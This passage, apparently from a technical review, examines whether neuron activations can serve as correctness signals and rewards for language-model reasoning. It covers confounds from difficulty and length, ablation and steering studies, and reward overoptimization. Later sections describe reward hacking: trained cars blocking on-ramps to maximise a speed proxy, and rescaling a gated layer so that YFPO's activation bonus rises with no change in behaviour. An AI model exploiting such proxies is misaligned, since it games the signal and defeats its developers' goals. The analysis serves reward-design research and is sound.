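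*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) judges individual reasoning steps from the pattern of connections between a model's features. The method beat the alternatives on every dataset, but here too the patterns that indicated errors differed between kinds of task. Training on several kinds together solved much of this problem, giving an AUC of 0.706 on GSM8K, compared with 0.702 for training on GSM8K alone. For code, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that what probes learn is not entirely specific to one benchmark.

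A probe that works on a new dataset has learned something general, but that could be how to recognise a hard question.

### How difficulty creates a correlation

Suppose that half of the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. The model answers 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones correctly. An activation signal is 1 on every answer to an easy question and 0 on every answer to a hard one. Overall, 55% of answers are correct, and the correlation between signal and correctness is

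$$r = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.55}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}\,\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}} \approx 0.70$$

The signal predicts correct answers with an AUC of 0.85. However, it is the same for right and wrong answers to the same question, so it can't distinguish between them.

If a developer uses this signal as the reward in GRPO, which compares each answer with other answers to the same question, every answer in a group gets the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing. Adding the signal to a reward for correct answers wouldn't help either, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any number added to every reward in the group.

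A real signal would vary slightly between answers, which could make training worse. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so if half of the answers have a signal of 0.999 and the other half 1.001, their advantages become −1 and +1. An outcome reward would give advantages of the same size to a group with half its answers right and half wrong. If the variation is unrelated to correctness, GRPO trains the model on noise.

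Difficulty can also hide a useful signal. Suppose that activations rise with effort, as pupil width does. On easy questions, the signal is 0.3 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones; on hard questions, it is 0.9 and 0.8. Right answers have the higher signal at both levels of difficulty, but most right answers are to easy questions and most wrong answers are to hard ones, so the overall average is 0.41 for right answers and 0.73 for wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at these averages would conclude that a higher signal predicts a wrong answer.

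Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the problem as a formula. The AUC compares right answers with wrong ones in pairs, and each pair comes either from the same question or from different questions. Therefore

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{overall}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. If a study has one answer per question, λ is zero, and the overall AUC can't show whether the signal distinguishes between attempts. More answers help less than one might expect. With 1,000 questions like those in the example and eight answers to each, fewer than one right–wrong pair in 2,000 would come from the same question.

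### How much of the signal is difficulty

Bulut predicted whether DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems were correct without looking at the model's activations or reasoning. The only input was whether the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded, and 92% of problems had only one other attempt. Across 192,315 solutions to 91,573 problems, the AUC was 0.873. Published probes of reasoning typically have AUCs between 0.79 and 0.95, so knowledge of a problem's difficulty alone could produce many of those results.

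Bulut then reconstructed a probe from an earlier study that had reported an AUC of 0.84 from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. The new data contained 256 attempts at each of 128 problems by a 7-billion-parameter model. The reconstructed probe had an AUC of 0.849 across problems. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its AUC within a problem was 0.496, no better than chance. It stayed close to chance at all ten points Bulut tested, up to 512 tokens.

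A probe trained across many problems could learn to detect a problem's difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the individual attempt. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations before training a new probe. Its AUC within problems was 0.49 after four tokens and peaked at 0.56 after 32. The activations therefore contained a little information about the attempt, but far less than the original result suggested.

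These results cover only the beginning of the reasoning, in one fairly small model. Zhang and colleagues read activations when a model reaches an answer, and Liang and colleagues read them at the end of the reasoning, when there may be much more to detect. Bulut predicts that Zhang and colleagues' figures would also shrink considerably in a comparison within problems. A probe that only gives a good estimate of difficulty could still help a developer decide which questions to give more computing time.

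Programming shows a similar pattern. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained six kinds of predictor on one set of programming problems and tested them on another. Predictions of correctness transferred fairly well, but largely because the predictors detected problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking different programs for the same problem.

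Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model's "yes" or "no" verdict on a program was right. For one of their two models, the best predictor was a probe on the part of the activations that controls the verdict. When they trained the probe on one programming language and tested it on another, its AUC was 0.09 higher than that of the model's stated probability. This advantage didn't appear consistently in the other model or on a new set of problems.

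Correctness may be hard to predict from activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with predictions based only on the question. Activations improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points at most when predicting correctness, which was within the noise, and by 7.4 points when predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. The paper argues that a model's activations must contain its decision to refuse, while correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world. A model that misremembers a date may have no internal sign of the mistake. Mathematics is more promising because a model can check its own steps without outside information.

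### Comparing answers to the same question

The best test of an activation signal is therefore to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The questions were artificial logic puzzles, and the probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. The probe scored the right answer higher than the wrong one in 74% of the 73 pairs.

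This is a much better result than Bulut's, and difficulty can't explain it. But a simple classifier using only the words in the same 48 tokens was right in 75% of the pairs, so the activations may have contained little that a reader couldn't have seen in the text. On GSM8K, the probe was right in only 53% of 253 pairs, with a confidence interval of 45% to 61%, so it's unclear whether it detected anything.

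Length is the other major confound. In a larger group of 237 pairs that included the 73, the right answer usually took longer to reach its conclusion. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer finished first, but in only 52% of the others. The probe's inputs were all the same length, so it must have detected early signs that a response would finish quickly. This also weakens Chen and colleagues' argument that their result isn't due to length. Comparing responses after the same number of tokens doesn't remove the effect of length if the opening already indicates how long the rest will be.

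Wrong answers can be longer or shorter than right ones. They are often longer because the model gets lost, but in two of the three problems where Bulut found a strong signal, the wrong answers were a quarter to a sixth as long as the right ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. Nagilla and colleagues' low-reward solutions were also typically much shorter, often because they were incomplete.

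A length limit can determine which answers count as wrong. In one of Kirin's experiments on GSM8K, 60.6% of answers were correct when the model could write at most 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that the checker could read were correct. A probe trained on the answers written under the 224-token limit would mostly have learned to predict which solutions would exceed that limit.

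Controlling for length shows what the activations add beyond a token count. One can argue that this control goes too far, because a model may be wrong because it skipped the reasoning, and a signal that detects this is detecting a real failure. But if length accounts for the whole signal, a developer can count the tokens instead of using activations.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) gives a good procedure for comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. It subtracts each problem's average activations and never trains and tests a probe on the same problem. For each problem, it calculates how often a right attempt scores higher than a wrong one, then averages the results across problems. It also compares its probes with the model's confidence. However, it reports the best result among several layers without testing that choice on separate data, which can make a weak signal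 look stronger.

A researcher could easily test whether YFPO's neuron score predicts which of two answers to the same problem is right. YFPO's training pairs already control for difficulty, but not for length or completeness. Qwen2-0.5B gets a little over a third of GSM8K problems right, so sampling several answers per problem should produce both right and wrong answers to many of them. The researcher could average the 1,024 neurons' activations over each answer and count how often the right answer scores higher. Repeating this with pairs of nearly equal length, and again with 1,024 random neurons, would show whether the chosen neurons predict correctness independently of length and better than random ones.

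The number of pairs needed depends on the strength of the signal. Suppose that the right answer has the higher score in 53% of pairs, as in the earlier example of a signal that detects the topic very well and correctness barely at all. With one pair per problem, an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level would require about

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

problems. GSM8K's test set is too small for that, but its training set has thousands more, and the neurons' scores require only one pass of the model over each answer. A signal as strong as the one in Kirin's logic puzzles would show up in a few dozen pairs.

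## What switching neurons off or up shows

A neuron's activation can predict correct answers without helping to produce them. To find out what neurons do, researchers change their activations while the model runs and see how its answers change. Ablation switches neurons off, and steering raises or lowers their activations by a chosen amount.

### What each intervention can show

The simplest ablation sets a neuron to zero at every token. If the model then solves fewer problems, this is either because it relied on the neuron or because the change itself caused mistakes. The change can cause mistakes because a neuron may rarely be at zero in normal use, so later layers receive an input unlike those in training. Mean ablation instead sets the neuron to its average activation, which removes its information about the particular problem but keeps its usual level.

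Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how much the choice can matter. They studied neurons that help models judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ only in one fact. They put every value *v* that a researcher could give the neuron on a common scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

Here *a* is the neuron's normal activation on the statement being tested, *a′* is its activation on the opposite statement, and *m* is halfway between them. On the λ scale, the normal activation is at 1, the opposite statement's activation is at −1, and a neutral value is at 0. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version, setting it to zero gives λ = 2 × 2 / (−2) = −2. Zeroing the neuron therefore pushes its signal twice as far from neutral towards "false" as the false statement would, rather than removing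 the signal. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average, but can be far from it for an individual pair of statements.

Steering can show that increasing the activation of certain neurons helps, at least in the model and at the strength tested. But it doesn't show that the model needs those neurons, because increasing the activation of others might help just as much.

Neither method shows that higher natural activation means better reasoning. A neuron can be essential to a model's arithmetic and still be just as active on wrong sums as on right ones. Steering a neuron's activation further up might help even if the neuron is naturally most active on the problems the model is most likely to get wrong. In the same way, painkillers reduce pain, although people who take more of them are often in more pain.

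### Finding value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report one of the largest ablation effects on reasoning. They looked for "value neurons", which predict whether the model will succeed, and "dopamine neurons", which respond when its chance of success changes. The names come from an analogy with brain cells. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, so each combines contributions from all the earlier layers.

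To find the value neurons in a layer, Xu and colleagues trained a probe to estimate the chance that the model would eventually give the right answer. They used temporal difference learning, which compares the probe's successive estimates:

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

*V(s_t)* is the estimate after *t* tokens, and γ is a discount close enough to 1 to ignore here. If the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.55 after a token, the error δ is 0.15. After the last token, the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) replaces the next estimate. Training reduces the squared errors, which gradually carries information about the result back to earlier tokens.

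The probe is a small network with one hidden layer. For each coordinate, Xu and colleagues added up the absolute values of the weights connecting it to this hidden layer, then discarded the coordinates with the smallest totals. The probe predicted success about as well with less than 1% of the coordinates as with all of them. Xu and colleagues called the remaining coordinates value neurons.

Most of these tests used the probe's estimate from before the model had written anything. Every attempt at a question starts from the same activations, so the estimate can reflect only how hard the question is for the model. It was only a moderately good guide to difficulty, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two tests, compared with 0.62 for question length. For the smallest model, question length did better on both tests. At the end of the response, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8,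 but Xu and colleagues generated only one response per question, so difficulty could still explain much of the higher score.

### Zeroing value neurons

Xu and colleagues then zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning. The model normally solves 75.2% of MATH500 problems. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of coordinates chosen at random, with a probe trained to predict the next token, or with Wanda, a network-pruning method.

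| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The difference from random coordinates is far too large to be chance. The next-token probe is also a good control, because it shows that selecting coordinates this way doesn't always find ones whose removal does serious damage.

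To check whether the damage was specific to reasoning, Xu and colleagues zeroed the value neurons in layer 2 and gave the model other tests. Accuracy fell by 40.2 points on GSM8K and by 16.0 points on ARC, a set of science questions. It rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 points on another. The researchers take this as a sign that the neurons are specifically related to reward.

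These results don't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that longer answers give the intervention more chances to cause an error. Solving a mathematics problem takes hundreds of tokens, while recalling a fact may take only a few. If zeroing the neurons gave each token a 0.2% chance of derailing the answer, whatever the subject, a 300-token solution would survive with probability 0.998³⁰⁰ = 0.55, and a five-token answer with probability 0.99. Accuracy on MATH500 would fall from 75.2% to about 41%, close to the observed 37.0%, and factual recall would hardly change. Testing the model on long answers that require no reasoning, such as summaries or stories, would separate the two explanations. This test would be especially useful for layer 5, since a model that solves only 1.2% of problems may no longer be writing coherent text.

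Zeroing value neurons may also do damage because their activations are unusually large. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found that many language models have a few coordinates in the last layer with extreme activations on most inputs. They traced these coordinates to a tendency to predict frequent words, which has little to do with reasoning. Zeroing a very large coordinate can also disturb all the others, because transformers rescale the residual stream's vector to a standard size before each layer uses it. If one coordinate is 100 and 99 others are about 1, zeroing the large one makes the others about ten times as large after rescaling.

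Xu and colleagues tested this possibility in layer 2 by zeroing coordinates chosen by four methods for finding unusually influential activations or weights. The most damaging of these choices lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for value neurons. Activation size is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, but a closer test would match each value neuron with a random coordinate of similar activation. Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary, noting that value neurons overlap with large activations and that a probe trained on different responses might not select the same neurons. They also credit an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

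The value neurons were fairly consistent across datasets and related models. The sets found with GSM8K, MATH500 and ARC overlapped more than chance would predict. About 44% of the top 1% in the original Qwen model were also in the top 1% of one version trained by reinforcement learning, and 45% were in the top 1% of another. Random sets would share about 1%. This suggests that reinforcement learning didn't create the value neurons. However, coordinates with unusually large activations would probably keep their positions too, so the overlap doesn't show what the neurons do.

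### Dopamine neurons as a score for each step

Dopamine neurons are more promising for a reward because they are meant to distinguish good steps from bad ones within a solution. To find them, Xu and colleagues stopped solutions at the end of each paragraph and had the model finish them many times. They scored each paragraph by how much it changed the share of correct completions, so a rise from 30% to 80% gave a score of 0.5. They then trained a probe to predict these scores from the average activations over each paragraph, and selected coordinates by their probe weights, as before.

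Xu and colleagues kept only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, both in training and evaluation. Even for these, the correlation between predicted and measured scores in the 7-billion-parameter model averaged only 0.28 across layers. With a threshold of 0.1, which includes many more ordinary steps, it was 0.15. They also show solutions in which one coordinate peaked at a key insight and dipped at an error, but a few examples can't show how often this happens.

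The probe was still useful for choosing between steps. At each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates and continued from the one with the highest predicted score. Averaged over three models, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing a candidate at random and 67.3% for using the model's own estimate of whether a candidate was correct. The gain over random choice ranged from 2.3 to 8.3 points. A probe trained on MATH500 also raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K, from 90.7% with random choice to 94.4%.

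This is better evidence than the AUCs for value neurons, because the probe compared continuations of the same solution, so difficulty can't explain its success. The size of the gain is less certain. Xu and colleagues used the best layer for each probe, and in two of the models, choosing at random beat greedy decoding by nearly 8 points, so the way the model generates text mattered about as much as the probe. The score also comes from a trained network, which can treat high activation as good in one coordinate and bad in another. The result therefore supports using a learned combination of activations, but not rewarding higher activation in every selected neuron.

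### Steering towards correct solutions

In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) introduced AdaRAS, a method that changes activations directly. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they worked with neurons inside the feed-forward layers. They had a model solve each problem many times and paired right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so problem difficulty can't explain which neurons they chose. For each neuron, they subtracted its average activation on the wrong solutions from its average on the right ones. They kept only neurons whose average was positive for one group and negative for the other, then selected the 50 with the largest differences, about 0.03% of all neurons.

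While the model writes an answer, AdaRAS adds a multiple of each neuron's difference to its activation at every token. This raises neurons that were more active in right solutions and lowers those that were more active in wrong ones. AdaRAS steers only when a separate classifier predicts from the prompt that the model will fail.

Dong and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with greedy decoding and reported gains of over 13 points on AIME. Their tests, which included the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, varied greatly in size, so the number of problems solved is more informative than the gain in points.

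| Test | Problems | Solved without steering | Solved with AdaRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23 | 11 | 14 |
| AIME 2025 | 22 | 9 | 12 |
| Older AIME problems | 150 | 71 | 79 |
| AMC-12 | 91 | 60 | 64 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 424 | 432 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,165 | 1,175 |
| HumanEval | 149 | 115 | 118 |
| MBPP | 378 | 260 | 273 |

The headline gains are three more problems solved on each of two very small tests. The rise in all eight scores is more impressive. But Dong and colleagues searched for the best steering strength, and if they used the test problems to find it, some of the improvement would come from that search.

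In a control experiment, steering randomly chosen neurons reduced the number of problems solved to 8 on AIME 2024 and 6 on AIME 2025. The total was 14 out of 45, compared with 20 without steering and 26 with AdaRAS. The choice of neurons therefore seems to matter, at least with greedy decoding.

The effect of AdaRAS almost disappeared when the model sampled its answers. With greedy decoding, AdaRAS raised the scores of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 8.7 points on AIME 2024 and 13.6 points on AIME 2025. Dong and colleagues also ran the model four times with its official sampling settings. Accuracy rose from 60.87% to 61.96% on AIME 2024, which is one more correct answer out of 92, and from 75.00% to 76.14% on AIME 2025, which is one more out of 88. They describe the sampling results as a consistent improvement, but differences this small could easily be noise.

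Their experiments with steering strength are more informative for designing a reward. Accuracy peaked at a strength of 0.3 on AIME 2024 and 0.4 on AIME 2025, then declined. By 0.7, the gain on AIME 2024 had disappeared. Steering 2,000 neurons instead of 50 also lowered accuracy on that test by about 6 points. If more activation helps only up to a point, a reward for activation needs to stop increasing there. YFPO's bonus, which applies to 1,024 neurons, has no such limit.

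It is also unclear whether AdaRAS has found anything specific to mathematics. Adjusting neurons chosen on AIME problems improved programming scores as much as, or slightly more than, adjusting neurons chosen on programming problems. The AIME neurons may support a general skill, such as checking constraints, or affect something less interesting, such as when the model stops exploring alternatives.

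An earlier steering study, Tang and colleagues' *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis* (2025), also selected reasoning neurons by differences in activation. Dong and colleagues describe its gains as limited.

### Testing whether the damage is specific

If zeroing a set of neurons damages a model's mathematics, language and general writing equally, this is weak evidence that they are mathematics neurons, because zeroing any neurons the whole network relies on would do the same. But some mathematics neurons might also help with other tasks, so broad damage doesn't rule this out.

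A better test would compare a set of neurons selected for mathematics, a set selected for language and a set chosen at random. The sets should be the same size and have similar activations in the same layers, so that removing each one disturbs the network by a similar amount. Researchers would ablate one set at a time and measure the model's performance on mathematics, on language and on predicting ordinary text. If the mathematics set is specific to mathematics, ablating it should harm mathematics much more than language or text prediction, and ablating the language set should harm language much more than mathematics.

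Han and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the neurons they had selected with pairs of nearly identical problems. They changed the neurons for one task at a time and measured the effect on every other task. In their main experiment, while the model worked on one problem, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from the other problem in the pair, such as 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15, rather than setting them to zero. These are the average drops in accuracy across six models.

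| Neurons changed | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Changing language neurons hardly affects reasoning, and changing formal reasoning neurons has little effect elsewhere, which is strong evidence of specificity. The model predicts only the next token in every task, so differences in answer length can't explain the results. The activations also come from similar problems, so general disruption is unlikely, although Han and colleagues found much the same pattern with zero and mean ablation.

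Unlike the ideal test, the experiment's main comparison uses neurons from other domains as the control, not random neurons with matched activations. This control is stricter in one respect, because those neurons are known to matter for something. Han and colleagues also judged fluency by reading examples of the models' output. Changing the physical reasoning neurons made the models reach wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences, while changing the language neurons caused grammatical errors but largely preserved the reasoning. "Formal reasoning" covers logic and computer code as well as arithmetic, so the table doesn't show that any neurons are specific to mathematics.

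Like the method that selected the neurons, the experiment shows that the right activations matter but not that higher ones do, which limits its support for using activations as a reward.

### How backup pathways can hide a real mathematics neuron

Ablation can also make a neuron look less important than it is. If two neurons can each carry a digit when a model adds numbers, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged. A researcher who tests them separately would conclude that the model needs neither, but removing both would show that it needs at least one.

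Researchers call it self-repair when other components make up for an ablated one. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of it isn't a response to damage at all. In each of four models, they found that one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for judging whether a statement was true. They then varied this signal and measured how the contribution of other components changed. Between the normal and opposite activations, the relationship was close to a straight line:

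$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

*E* is how much a component supports the correct verdict, "own" is the part of that support that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and γ is the strength of the component's connection to them. When γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning it pushes against the main signal during normal operation.

For example, suppose a counterweight has an own value of 1 and a γ of −3. Normally λ is 1, so it contributes −2. If a researcher neutralises the main neuron, λ becomes 0 and the counterweight's contribution rises to +1, a gain of 3. If the main neuron had been contributing 5, the total therefore falls by only 2. The gain comes from removing the counterweight's opposition to the main neuron, not from a new response that makes up for the loss.

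Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 were reliably connected to them, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion could be very different among other components. They also studied only true-or-false verdicts at a single token. A model writing a long mathematical solution has many more opportunities to recover from an ablation, for instance by correcting a wrong sum.

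Removing neurons in groups helps uncover backup neurons. Ahmad and colleagues describe a method by Gong and colleagues that first removes the main components and then measures how much more the remaining ones matter. If ablating YFPO's 1,024 neurons had little effect on mathematics, the same procedure could show whether other neurons had compensated.

Counterweights also make it harder to choose which neurons to reward. Some of the components that Ahmad and colleagues studied are clearly linked to words such as "true" and "false", yet push against the correct verdict in normal use. A neuron linked to mathematical words could similarly push against the right answer, so rewarding higher activation in that neuron could make the model worse at mathematics.

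## Why rewarding a signal can break its link with capability

Suppose researchers found neurons that were selective for mathematics and whose activation predicted correct answers and helped to produce them. The evidence would come from a model that nobody had trained to activate those neurons. Once a developer rewards their activation, training favours any change that raises it, including changes that do not make the model better at mathematics.

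### When a correlated signal becomes a target

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a formal account of how this happens. It starts from a base policy, which for a language model is the model before this stage of training. A proxy reward is *r*-correlated if its correlation *r* with the true reward, measured on the base policy's behavior, is above zero. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy.

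One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated in ordinary driving. But automated cars trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind the automated cars stood still, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the original correlation contained almost no information about what would happen if a car did.

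Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point can prevent this. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

*J* is a policy's average reward. π₀ is the base policy, and π is the trained policy. *R* is the true reward, *R̃* is the proxy, and each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. χ² measures how much training changed the policy. If training makes half of the model's responses twice as likely and eliminates the other half, χ² is 1.

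The proxy's gain, in standard deviations, can never exceed √χ². The right-hand side is therefore positive only if training achieves more than √(1 − *r*²) of the largest gain possible for that amount of change. This threshold is 44% when *r* = 0.9 and 95% when *r* = 0.3. With a weak correlation, nearly all of the change must go toward raising the proxy, so the bound guarantees almost nothing, although the outcome may still be good.

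The experiments support the general idea. In one, a large reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, supplied the true reward for a language model's answers, and a smaller one served as the proxy. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With the usual penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much the policy has changed, the true reward was 16.81, and with a χ² penalty it was 16.94. Both penalty results are for the best penalty strength, which a developer could find only by measuring the true reward.

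### Choosing the best of many answers

The simplest way to optimize a signal is to have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a proxy that equals the true reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*. If both are normally distributed, the expected true reward of an answer with proxy value *x̂* is

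$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \bigl(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Measured in standard deviations, the gain on the goal is *r* times the gain on the signal, where *r* is the correlation between the two. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on the signal. If the correlation is 0.3, that answer is on average only 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations above the mean on the goal, compared with 1.77 if a perfect checker had chosen the answer.

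In this model, choosing from more answers always helps, though slowly. That changes if the signal fails badly on a few rare answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a page of repeated equations, with a signal 5 standard deviations above its mean and quality 3 standard deviations below its mean. The overall correlation between signal and quality falls only from 0.30 to 0.28. The table gives the expected gain in quality, in standard deviations.

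| Answers to choose from | Signal fails nowhere | Signal fails on 1 answer in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | −1.54 |

Among 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a page of equations, and selecting by the signal will pick it. A researcher who checked the signal on 200 answers beforehand would miss the problem about four times out of five.

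Gao and colleagues observed this kind of rise and fall in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true judge and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion, to imitate it. As they optimized a language model against the imitations, the true score first rose and then fell. For choosing the best of *n* answers, the true score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

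where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β. They proposed the formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were little better than chance.

Training directly on preference pairs doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern for methods like DPO. It also found that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length, which is a concern for experiments on a model as small as Le's.

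A later result connects the safe amount of optimization to the amount of evidence behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 600 to 360,000, therefore raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimization has no evidence to draw on.

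They tested the dependence on *M* with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% with noisy ones, but a plain logarithm fitted equally well for their smallest proxy.

The theory assumes that everything known about the true reward comes from comparisons, so it doesn't directly apply to neurons, which may carry useful information from the model's original training. But Le chose the neurons for their relevance on mathematical text, without comparing right and wrong answers. No formula gives how far a model can be optimized on such a signal before the signal stops tracking capability, so a developer would have to measure it.

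### Two ways to raise an activation reward

In all of these studies, the proxy scores only the policy's behavior. A neuron's activation depends on both the text and the weights of the model that processes it. Training can therefore raise an activation reward by changing the text the model writes, or by changing the weights so that the same text activates the neurons more.

A developer can separate the effect of changed answers from the effect of changed weights by scoring both models' answers with both the original and the trained model. Suppose the original model scores its own answers at 0.50 and the trained model's answers at 0.53, while the trained model scores the same two sets at 0.65 and 0.68. The reward has risen by 0.18, from 0.50 to 0.68, with 0.03 coming from the text and 0.15 from the weights.

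Weight changes that raise activations may still improve the model, since processing a problem more thoroughly might also raise them. But if the changes are not improvements, penalties on changed behaviour offer no protection. If the weights change without altering any output probability, the KL divergence and χ² are both zero, however much the reward has risen.

YFPO's preference pairs are fixed texts, so it relies entirely on changes to the weights. The question is whether its reward can rise without any change in behaviour.

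### Rescaling a gated layer

In the first version of YFPO, it can. Write the gated feed-forward layer as

$$a_j(x) = \mathrm{Swish}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\,v_j$$

where *g_j* and *u_j* are neuron *j*'s weights in the gate and up projections, *a_j* is its activation and *v_j* is its value, stored in the down projection. Now multiply *u_j* by a positive number *c* and divide *v_j* by *c*:

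$$a_j'(x) = c\,a_j(x), \qquad a_j'(x)\,\frac{v_j}{c} = a_j(x)\,v_j$$

The activation is *c* times as large, but the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream. For example, with *c* = 10 an activation of −0.88 becomes −8.8, and the layer multiplies it by a value one-tenth as large. Every later layer receives the same input, so the model gives the same answers with the same probabilities.

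This property of gated layers is well known, and both *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describe it. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that it doesn't extend to the gate projection, because Swish is curved, so scaling its input changes the output by a different factor.

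The first version of YFPO averages the absolute activations of 1,024 neurons. Rescaling all of them by *c* multiplies both responses' scores by *c*, and so the neuron reward margin *m* as well. The DPO part of the loss depends only on output probabilities, so it stays the same:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{YFPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\,c\,m$$

If *m* is positive, the loss falls without limit as *c* grows. With *c* = 100, a bonus of 0.005 becomes 0.5, but the model still solves the same problems. DPO's starting loss is only 0.69, so the bonus is large by comparison.

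The relevance scores that Le used to select the neurons don't have this weakness. Relevance depends on the activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the output, so *c* cancels. Two models with identical behaviour would therefore have the same relevance scores for these neurons but could receive very different rewards.

Developers sometimes rescale models like this for practical reasons. Kim notes that some compression methods transfer scale between activations and weights. Rescaling can also distort other measurements. In one of Kim's experiments, two versions of a model made identical predictions but had differently scaled attention weights. After Kim removed the attention heads with the smallest gradients from each, one version was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%.

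The derivation proves the shortcut exists, but there is no evidence that Le's training used it. The bonus directly encourages larger up-projection weights but doesn't directly encourage smaller matching values in the down projection. If only the up projection grows, the neurons have more effect on the output, which may help or harm the model's answers.

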